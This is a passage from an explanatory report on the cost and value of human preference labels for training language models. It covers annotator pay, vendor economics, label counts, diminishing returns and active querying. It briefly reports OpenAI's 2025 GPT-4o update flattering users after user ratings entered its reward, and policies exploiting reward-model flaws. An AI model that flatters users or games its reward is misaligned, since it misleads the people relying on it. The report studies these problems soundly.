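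Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and to data in which each pair appears only once. Their method fits a rough reward model and a rough prediction of response times, then combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the result. They proved that, for linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. The method also beat ordinary training on pairs of AI-generated images from a public dataset. Again, the times were simulated, and a reward model stood in for the people who made the choices.

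Response times may also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators value A 1 point higher than B, and 20 value B 6 points higher than A. On average B is ahead by 0.4 points, but by the Bradley-Terry formula A wins 59% of the choices. Choices alone can therefore point to the wrong output if the goal is the highest average reward. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that adding response times makes it possible to recover the average, even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that choices alone are not always enough to adapt a reward model to annotators absent from its training data, but that choices with response times are enough if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

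Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real response times from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared the estimated preferences with an average over the participants, on a scale where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, and adding response times raised this to 0.998. The angle between the estimate and the average fell from between 6 and 7 degrees to under 4, though the estimate from choices alone was already close.

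The method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold. If some people are less cautious, it will treat their quick choices as strong preferences and give them too much weight.

Kaufmann and colleagues rank each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest and use only the order, which avoids comparing the speed of different people. With simulated response times, their method matched ordinary training with 17% to 39% fewer labels. It performed poorly with the real response times in MultiPref, and they concluded that time was not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset. This is possibly because the recorded times also included stating the strength of each preference, rating several qualities and giving reasons.

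Even without these extra questions, reading time would hide much of the signal in response times. By the earlier estimates, a pair of 800-word answers takes 416 seconds to read and 5 seconds to decide. If a strong preference halves the decision time, the total falls by 0.6%, far less than the variation in how fast people read. For two 100-word answers, it falls by 3.7%. Response times should therefore work better for images and short robot clips than for text.

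A fast answer can also mean that the annotator did not look carefully. In an earlier study in which people tried to spot human writing, the fastest quarter of the answers were close to random, but a method that treats speed as strength of preference would give them the most weight. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* names crowdworkers' wandering attention as a limitation and suggests eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers. Eye tracking would require equipment and set-up time, so the response-time signal would no longer be free to collect.

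## What a human judgement costs to buy

An AI company can hire annotators itself or buy labels from a data vendor, which recruits the annotators, assigns the work and delivers the results. A vendor charges more than it pays its workers, so the hourly price w in the cost formulas is higher than the annotator's wage.

### From contract to delivery

Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Finding a vendor can be the first obstacle, because good vendors have more demand than they can meet and favour large budgets and famous customers. They often discount the first batches to win buyers. Their standard terms often forbid the buyer to release the results openly, and some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

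The two sides then agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases. Buyers have to book specialist work, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. Because the data needs to be on-policy, the buyer must have the right version of its model ready on the booked date. If training runs late, the vendor may not have the same annotators free a month later.

Applicants to Mercor, a large San Francisco vendor, fill in a form and then take an interview with an AI system, which staff review, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, bianet reports. At that rate, 50 to 100 people apply for every place, and if each spent half an hour applying, together they would spend 25 to 50 unpaid hours. Prolific, a British platform, asks less of applicants, who take a skills test of 10 to 15 minutes.

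Buyers discard the most labels in the first weeks of delivery, which are for calibration. In an invented example, the usable share of six equal batches is 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The average is 72.5%, so each usable comparison costs 24% more than if the share had been 90% from the start. Six more batches at 90% would reduce the extra cost to 11%, which is one reason to keep a vendor once the work is going well. An early discount would also offset some of the loss.

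Checking labels also adds to the cost. If a reviewer repeats one comparison in five, k rises by 0.2. The buyer also pays for rejected labels unless the vendor replaces or refunds them.

By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see its model improve. Lambert warns that an inexperienced team may see no gain and still have to collect the remaining batches, using outputs from a model it no longer trusts. He thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. Such labels can pass every quality check, so the usable share u does not account for this waste.

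### What annotators earn

The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour in December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms, and put typical pay at $35 to $150 an hour. The adverts cover work from transcription to robotics, so they are only a rough guide to the pay for comparing answers.

Experts are paid much more. Prolific offers general AI trainers up to $25 an hour and lawyers up to $150, although its adverts for both describe the same screening test and nearly the same arrangement.

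The next table separates three kinds of advertised pay. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's pay ranges. The medians for the lowest- and highest-paying platform in each field come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The last column gives the top rates in press reports. The psychiatry rate comes from CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the law and software rates from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the finance rate from Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*

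| Field | Mercor's range | Lowest and highest platform median | Top rate in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 | $37 and $180 | $350 (psychiatry) |
| Law | $60–150 | $20 and $141 | $400 (civil rights attorney) |
| Finance | $60–180 | $18 and $180 | $1,000 (venture capital partner) |
| Software | – | $30 and $110 | $120 |

The top rates that make headlines are a poor guide to ordinary pay. Pay varies widely between platforms, partly because they hire in different countries. Even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

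Average pay is harder to establish. Mercor gave its average as $86 an hour in January 2026, and later reports give $105 and $111. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said about $125. All of these figures come from the company, and an average over adverts would overstate typical earnings if the best-paid roles offer few hours. Mercor's compilation of pay data from three job sites, cited by Dagens PS, gives an average of $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks.

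Some specialists do receive the advertised pay. An Italian lawyer told the magazine Fast Company that his assignments start at around $80 an hour, and a doctor said the work matched his medical pay. A journalist told Nieman Lab that she earned about $35 an hour on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The lowest figures come from LinkedIn, where some workers described pay as low as €3 an hour. Dagens PS compares these accounts with adverts from a company that promised Swedish speakers at least €26. Individual accounts cannot show what pay is typical, and non-disclosure agreements make it harder to collect more.

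Contractors may also get few hours of work, which an hourly rate doesn't show. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. That is about $133 a day each, or roughly nine hours of work a week at $105 an hour.

Mercor's announcement *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If 30,000 people are at work, they make up about 0.6% of that network, so most of the five million have probably signed up but are not currently earning anything.

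### What vendors keep

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, based on financial documents, that Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

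Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before contractors receive their share. The available source for that share, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), is a Chinese summary of the same article. It reports that contractors receive about two thirds of revenue. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The summary wrongly describes the 70% growth as growth over the same period a year earlier, so its other numbers may also be unreliable.

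They do fit Mercor's public statements. Two thirds of $614 million, spread over 181 days, is about $2.3 million a day. Mercor's website listed a daily payout of about $2 million in January, and the New York Times reported more than $4 million in August, after the company had grown a great deal.

The biggest revenue figures in the press are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, more than three times what the company had taken in since January. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that the annualised figure had risen to $3 billion by the end of October.

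Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. It attributes the increase to greater scale and a different mix of business, so the forecast does not necessarily mean lower pay for annotators.

This revenue figure doesn't show how much companies spend on preference comparisons. Foody's announcement describes a business that sells tests of AI systems, training data and simulated workplaces where agents can practise. Experts also write difficult questions, model answers and marking rubrics. Dividing $614 million by the price of a comparison therefore wouldn't give the number of comparisons companies bought.

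### The price of one usable comparison

Leaving out the fixed cost F, the cost formulas give the price of one usable comparison as

Price = k × t × w / u

The two examples below assume that the vendor pays out two thirds of what it charges, as Mercor does overall.

- A general annotator earns $50 an hour, the rate that CBS News reports for Mercor's generalists. The buyer pays $75, and a comparison of two short answers takes one minute.
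- A doctor earns $180 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range. The buyer pays $270, and a comparison of two long answers takes seven minutes.

One judgement then costs $1.25 from the general annotator and $31.50 from the doctor. The table shows how the price of a usable comparison changes with the number of annotators and the usable share.

| Annotators per comparison (k) | General, u = 84% | General, u = 50% | Doctor, u = 84% | Doctor, u = 50% |
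|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.49 | $2.50 | $37.50 | $63 |
| 3 | $4.46 | $7.50 | $112.50 | $189 |
| 5 | $7.44 | $12.50 | $187.50 | $315 |

If three annotators judge each comparison and 84% of comparisons are usable, a $500,000 contract buys about 112,000 usable general comparisons or 4,400 from doctors. Even with only one doctor per comparison, each usable comparison costs slightly more than the $36 that Christiano and colleagues estimated for labelling an entire Atari game in 2017.

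The doctor's judgement costs 25 times as much as the general annotator's. It takes 7 times as long and the hourly rate is 3.6 times as high, so the extra time raises the cost more than the higher rate does.

Across ordinary text projects, time also varies more than the other factors in the price. Measured times for comparing language model answers range from 45 to 419 seconds, a factor of nine. Going from one annotator to five multiplies the price by five, typical advertised pay varies by a factor of about four, and a fall in the usable share from 84% to 50% raises the price by a factor of 1.7. Pay varies more than time only at the extremes, such as between a $12 task and a $400 attorney.

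A buyer often cannot change the length of the answers or the expertise they require, but can change k, the number of annotators per comparison. Going from three annotators to one cuts the price by two thirds, while raising the usable share from 84% to 100% cuts it by only 16%. A single judgement is less reliable, but at the 20% error rate used earlier for text, one bit of information from general annotators still costs less with one judgement (a little over $5) than with three (about $7.60). Single judgements are therefore the better buy for training a reward model, but paying for three may be justified for a test set, where each label has to be right.

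Fixed costs matter most when labels are cheap. If a project spends $20,000 on instructions, screening and tools for 10,000 comparisons, each comparison costs $2 more. That more than doubles the price of a general comparison with one annotator but adds only 5% to the price of the doctor's comparison.

The buyer's price also depends on which of the annotators' hours are paid. If annotators train, wait or finish late tasks without pay, w looks lower because they bear part of the cost.

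### Costs that fall on workers

The communications expert in the bianet article, who received no pay for tasks that ran over the limit, also lost hours as the project's workforce tripled. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Foody, by contrast, says demand from AI companies is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Both accounts can be true, since a vendor may lack specialists in one field while generalists on another project compete for tasks.

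Suppose an annotator on $50 an hour does three 20-minute tasks, and one goes unpaid because it runs slightly over the time limit. The annotator earns about $33 for the hour. If they also waited half an hour for the tasks to appear, their pay falls to about $22 an hour.

A lawsuit against Scale AI makes similar complaints. It alleges that the company promised workers $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Benzinga adds that the complaint accuses Scale of docking pay when tasks took longer than estimated, taking periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moving people to lower-paid projects.

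Scale disputed the claims but later agreed to the $12.5 million settlement, which would end the dispute without a trial to decide whether they are true. A California court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The fund covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account by the law firm King & Siegel.

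A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software so that the company can check they are not cutting corners, Futurism reports. She said Mercor had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. In such cases, a buyer would be paying $75 or $270 an hour for labels that an AI model could have supplied directly.

Monitoring creates a security risk because the vendor has to store what it records. In April 2026, workers filed several class actions against Mercor after a security breach that, according to bianet, exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed it by July.

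Work can also stop without warning. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, describes a project meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months, or about 170 hours. The project ended one morning after two weeks, when the writer had worked 20 hours. One of bianet's interviewees had spent two years on a project for the Russian technology company Yandex when he and his 30-person team learned by email that it was over. Futurism reports that Mercor dismissed thousands of labellers and then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

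Vendors usually answer that contractors can choose when and how much to work, but this is true only while a project has work to offer. Some contractors do value the flexibility, and Longreads quotes a Verge investigation which found that people with the right expertise, speed and luck could make decent money. Lambert's account of the market suggests that work stops so often because buyers order labels in short bursts that follow a model's training schedule. These stops can also cost the buyer money, because annotators who have learned its instructions may be gone by the next contract, and their replacements will need the same training and calibration.

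## How much human feedback can be collected, and how much more of it helps

A usable comparison costs from about one dollar to several hundred, so a developer's total cost depends heavily on how many comparisons it collects. Few developers publish that number.

### Published counts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which OpenAI used to train a summarising model. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports 20,000 comparisons for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web for its answers.

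*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) counts 46,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 45,000 about avoiding harm in the Anthropic data it used. Anthropic's annotators probably made more judgements, since *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that Anthropic left out comparisons in which the annotator chose the weakest level of preference.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected far more, over 1 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, for the chat version of its Llama 2 model.

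The last column of the table shows how long the work would take at one minute per judgement, for a sense of scale.

| Year | Project | Human judgements | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's summaries | 64,832 comparisons | 1,081 |
| 2021 | WebGPT | 20,000 comparisons | 333 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | – |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | About 91,000 comparisons | 1,517 |
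| 2023 | Llama 2 | Over 1 million comparisons | Over 16,667 |
| 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Over 40,000 samples, at least three judgements each | Over 2,000 |

No hours are given for InstructGPT because its contractors ranked several outputs at a time, so the 198,000 to 1.2 million pairs in their rankings are not separate judgements.

Developers have replaced the models in the pre-2025 entries several times since. Meta's million comparisons were for training a commercial model, while the 40,000 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* are a public research dataset, so the drop is not evidence that companies now use fewer. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The leading laboratories do not disclose how many human comparisons they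 used for their latest models, how long each comparison took or how many people judged it.

### From comparisons to working years

The next table converts numbers of comparisons into labour, assuming one annotator per comparison and a working year of 2,000 hours. One minute is enough to compare two short answers, and comparing two long ones took 419 seconds in the measurement given earlier. The hour for comparing two long agent tasks is an assumption.

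| Time per judgement | 1 million comparisons | 1 billion comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16,667 hours (8 years) | 16.7 million hours (8,333 years) |
| 419 seconds | 116,389 hours (58 years) | 116 million hours (58,194 years) |
| 1 hour | 1 million hours (500 years) | 1 billion hours (500,000 years) |

These totals are minimums. If three annotators judged each comparison and only 84% of the judgments were usable, a million long comparisons would take about 208 working years instead of 58.

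A large company can easily collect a million comparisons. At one minute each, about 30 full-time annotators could make Llama 2's million comparisons in 14 weeks. At 419 seconds each, finishing in the same time would take about 208 annotators. Mercor's 30,000 active contractors, who each work about nine hours a week, could judge a million pairs of long answers in three days.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) project that a method that chooses its questions carefully could learn as much from 1 million labels as a standard method learns from 1 billion. The same contractors would need more than eight years to make a billion comparisons of long answers, even if they did nothing else.

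### Why labels age

A developer cannot simply stockpile labels, because the policy changes and starts producing answers that the old labels do not cover. Touvron and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons as they improved Llama 2. For comparisons involving images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes drawing answers from a pool of Meta's best recent models and updating the pool every week.

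New labels also become harder to produce as a model improves. Touvron and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair became harder to tell apart as Llama 2 got better. Suppose two answers are known to differ in reward by 2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the better one 88% of the time, so each choice gives 0.47 bit of information about which is better. If the answers differ by only 0.5, annotators pick the better one 62% of the time and each choice gives 0.04 bit. An annotator would have to make about 11 of these close choices to supply as much information as one of the easier ones, and people usually take longer over close choices.

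Asghari and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels with Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They compared several ways of collecting up to 200,000 choices:

- In the offline version, every choice concerned outputs of the starting model.
- In the periodic version, the team retrained the model after every 25,600 choices and collected the next ones on its new outputs.
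- In the online version, the model changed after every 64 choices.

With the same number of choices, the periodic and online versions beat the starting model much more often than the offline version did. The periodic version better isolates the effect of fresh feedback, because the online version also used a different training rule. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices in place of people, so the experiment did not include the fatigue or changing standards that human annotators might show between rounds.

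Collecting fresh labels this way also requires repeated training. For 200,000 choices, the periodic version needs about eight rounds, and annotators have to wait for each new model or work on something else. Lambert warns that labels often go stale before anyone uses them if a team's training system is not ready when a batch arrives.

### Old labels still help

Developers can still use old labels. Stiennon and colleagues retrained their models on all the labels collected so far, and so did the periodic version in the Gemma experiments. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* points out that labels gathered independently of the policy are easier to get and more varied, which can improve training.

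Stronger evidence comes from labels on text that the policy, the model to be trained later, did not write. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They paired answers that forum users had written to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 800,000 such pairs agreed with 62.8% of real users' choices between chatbot answers. ArmoRM, an existing reward model of similar size trained on ordinary preference data, agreed with 60.2%. On RewardBench, a broader test, the forum-trained model scored 84.4% and ArmoRM scored 89.8%. Training on votes from the mathematics forum alone gave nearly the same results as training on votes from all the forums, which means that much of what the model learned applied to other subjects.

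Forum votes can also make a small set of new labels more useful. Wang, Lin and colleagues started from their reward models and trained them further on three preference datasets, with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. The benefit was largest when data was scarce, with gains of more than 10% on some tests. Anthropic had used the same idea by 2022. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic trained its reward models on StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia data before training them on annotators' comparisons.

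Existing preference pairs can be useful even when their labels are wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million after people and AI models checked them. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs where the checks suggested the label was reversed. Adding these pairs raised the average to 88.6.

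Most of the 40 million labels had not come from people, so this is better evidence that checking old data helps than that human judgement has lasting value. The tests also used fixed pairs of answers, and a reward model can do well on those but still misjudge the unusual answers that a policy learns to produce during training.

### Small gains from more prompts

It is hard to establish how much additional human labels help, because many studies increase something other than the number of labels. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of prompts used to train the policy, the number of answers per prompt, the sizes of the models, and the number of mathematics solutions used to train the reward model. It did not vary the number of human comparisons, though Asghari and colleagues cite it as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains.

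A 9-billion-parameter policy trained on more than 200,000 prompts improved quickly at first and then hardly at all, even though its reward kept rising. Sampling more than four answers per prompt helped little. The average score over five tests rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with 16. Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

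These results measure how much extra computing helps, since the reward model, rather than an annotator, scores the additional answers. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the gains. If so, better labels might improve results even when more prompts do not.

In the paper's experiment on the reward model itself, the researchers trained it on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. Its choices improved as they added either questions or solutions per question, but for a given amount of data, adding questions helped more. For example, 5 solutions to each of the 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each of one eighth of them both make 55,000 solutions, but the first set covers eight times as many questions. A mathematics solution is right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste. If it does, a project should spread its annotators' hours over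 many prompts before paying for more comparisons on the same ones.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also added 5 million prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the answers above a strong reference answer. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored higher because of flaws in the reward model.

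Shen and colleagues then kept only the new prompts whose answers scored in the lowest tenth, about half a million of the five million, and started training with coding and mathematics, where programs and known solutions make scores harder to exploit. Models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters trained this way did better than those trained on the original prompts, so the selected prompts helped more than adding all five million.

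### What more labels buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did vary the number of labels, from 600 to 300,000. They began with a mathematical limit on how much the average reward can rise:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the spread of reward among possible answers. K measures how far training may move the policy from its starting point, and p is the share of answers relevant to a new prompt. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

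The idea behind the formula is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the policy can at best learn to give the best relevant answer among them. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The formula also explains why labels and training have to grow together. If K is small, the policy cannot move far enough to make full use of the labels, but if K is much larger than the labels support, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

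Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model scored the picks. With the smallest model, the square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain and an ordinary logarithm explained 99.0%. The two curves fit almost equally well, but a straight line explained only 57%, so doubling the labels does not double the gain.

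The table uses the fitted curve to split the gain from 600 to 300,000 labels into steps, and shows how much work each step would take at 419 seconds per judgement.

| Increase in labels | Extra annotator-hours | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 629 | 41% |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 6,285 | 36% |
| 60,000 to 300,000 | 27,933 | 23% |

An hour of work in the first step produced about 80 times as much improvement as an hour in the last. Random labelling errors did not change this pattern much. Even when a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones in one version, the gain followed the same kind of curve.

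The design may exaggerate how quickly returns fall. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so 600 labels covered two prompts and 300,000 covered only 1,000. Human projects usually spread their labels over many more prompts, an approach Hou and colleagues found more useful. Aouad and colleagues also say that human preferences, real policy training and comparisons chosen based on earlier answers still need to be tested.

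When reward models are trained on real human votes, the benefit of more data depends on what the model has to judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, prediction errors fell steadily at every model size on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as ones with a false fact inserted. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

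That last result matters because developers depend most on people for subjective preferences, but it may partly reflect the tests. The models became less influenced by style as they were trained on more votes, while some of the subjective tests rewarded long or elaborate answers. A model that ignored length would lose points on those tests even if it had become better at predicting people's preferences.

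How much additional feedback helps also depends on its quality. In an early version of their data, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model. Adding checked pairs kept helping, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

They also measured the effect of giving annotators more help with each label. The starting model scored 71.0 on average:

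| How annotators checked the pairs | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also saw notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also used search engines, AI assistants and other tools under a strict protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Looking things up takes longer than plain reading, but the full protocol produced eight times the gain. When the benefit of more labels is shrinking this fast, a project with spare hours may gain more from checking facts than from collecting more quick labels. The three groups contained different pairs of a similar type, and models trained on the unchecked groups differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from plain reading could therefore be due to chance, but the gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained that way.

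### Feedback from users

One objection to these labour totals is that millions of people already use chatbots and could supply the labels without pay. Many products ask them to. Lambert describes two common methods: thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, and side-by-side displays that ask the user to pick one of two answers. Depending on the application, he notes, developers either train future models on these preferences or only use them to compare models. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and their developers train on the user's selection.

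A widely used chatbot can collect enough feedback. If it gave 100 million answers a day and users rated one in 100, the developer would get a million ratings a day. These ratings would also be on-policy, because they would be about the model people are using now.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes almost no extra time, since the user has already read the answer. But it rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it does not fit the Bradley-Terry model directly. Developers need another training method, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Side-by-side choices do fit the model, but the user has to read a second answer, which takes over three minutes if it is 800 words long. A million users who each read one in full would spend about 56,000 hours in total. Many will presumably skim or click at random instead, to get on with their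 work.

Public voting sites collect comparisons from volunteers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site received about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. About 77% of the conversations were in English. At the site's rate of 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, collecting a million votes would take 500 to 1,000 days. The votes it received were spread over more than 50 models, with about 8,000 per model, so a single developer gets few labels on its own latest outputs.

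The forum data shows how much depends on who votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites:

| Source of votes | Agreement with chatbot users | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |

With equal numbers of pairs, StackExchange votes helped much more than votes from the other sources. A likely reason is that people on a professional question-and-answer site vote for answers that work, while people elsewhere often vote for jokes or popular opinions.

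Product users also decide when to give feedback, which can distort the results. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Then about 64% of the ratings are positive, far below the 90% satisfaction rate. If unhappy users are especially likely to rate responses on one topic, the model may appear worse at that topic than it is, and collecting more clicks won't correct this.

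Users are rarely trained to check answers. On the French voting site Compar:IA, bold text and greater length raised an answer's chance of winning. A user who asks a medical question because they do not know the answer also has little basis for noticing a wrong one.

People who judge answers to their own prompts, as product users always do, may prefer answers that agree with them. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether one person should write the prompt and another should judge the answer to avoid this.

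In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. The following month, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Early tests with users had looked positive, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

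Developers can look for such effects by asking trained annotators who did not write the prompts to judge a sample of the same answers. Judging 1,000 long comparisons at 419 seconds each would take 116 annotator-hours. That is little time for checking millions of free labels, but developers have to repeat the check whenever the model or its users change.

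## Choosing questions so that fewer are needed

When a developer picks pairs at random, the reward model can already predict many of the answers, so annotators spend time on pairs that do little to improve it. In active querying, a program searches many possible comparisons and asks a person only about those whose answers should improve the reward model most. This has worked in small robot problems and in one large simulated experiment with a language model, but several other studies found it no better than picking at random.

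### Finding what the reward model does not know

A single reward model makes one prediction per pair, and that number does not show whether hundreds of similar labels support it or none. Active methods therefore keep several reward models, or a probability distribution over possible rewards, and repeat four steps:

1. Train the reward models on all the labels so far, with some random variation so that they differ where labels are scarce.
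2. Have the policy produce many more candidate pairs than people will judge.
3. Let each reward model predict the annotator's choice, and select the pairs on which the predictions differ most.
4. Show these pairs to an annotator and update every reward model with the answers.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels. For every pair they showed to people, they drew ten candidates, and they kept the pairs with the highest variance across the three models' predictions. They called this a crude approximation and wrote that they would ideally choose pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer.

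Expected information gain comes closer to that ideal. It is the same subtraction that earlier gave the cost of annotators' mistakes, with H again standing for entropy:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the reward were known)

The second term averages over the candidate rewards. It is high when the person would be close to guessing.

Suppose a chatbot's user wants either brief answers or detailed ones, and the program considers both equally likely. It can show one of four pairs:

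| Pair | A wins if the user wants brevity | A wins if the user wants detail | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is much shorter than B | 95% | 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.71 bit |
| A is slightly shorter than B | 70% | 30% | 1.00 bit | 0.88 bit | 0.12 bit |
| A and B are almost identical | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| B contains an obvious error | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bit | 0.29 bit | 0 |

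The first pair is the best question, with six times the gain of the second. If the user picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they want brevity from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. Another question of the same kind would now add only 0.17 bit, because the program can predict the answer with about 90% confidence. The program should next ask about something else it does not know about the user.

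The variance between the two predictions ranks these pairs in the same order. It is 0.20 for the first pair, 0.04 for the second and zero for the other two. Disagreement between reward models can therefore serve as an easily computed substitute for information gain, provided that the models differ where they lack data.

### Why the most uncertain pair can be a bad question

The first three pairs in the table all have an uncertainty of one bit, so a program that selects questions only for unpredictable answers is as likely to pick the useless question as the useful one. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To split the range in half, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities,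 but nobody can see the difference, so the person answers more or less at random.

Their target was volume removal, then a popular way of choosing questions for robots, which tries to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. For two options, its score is

1 − (P(A)² + P(B)²)

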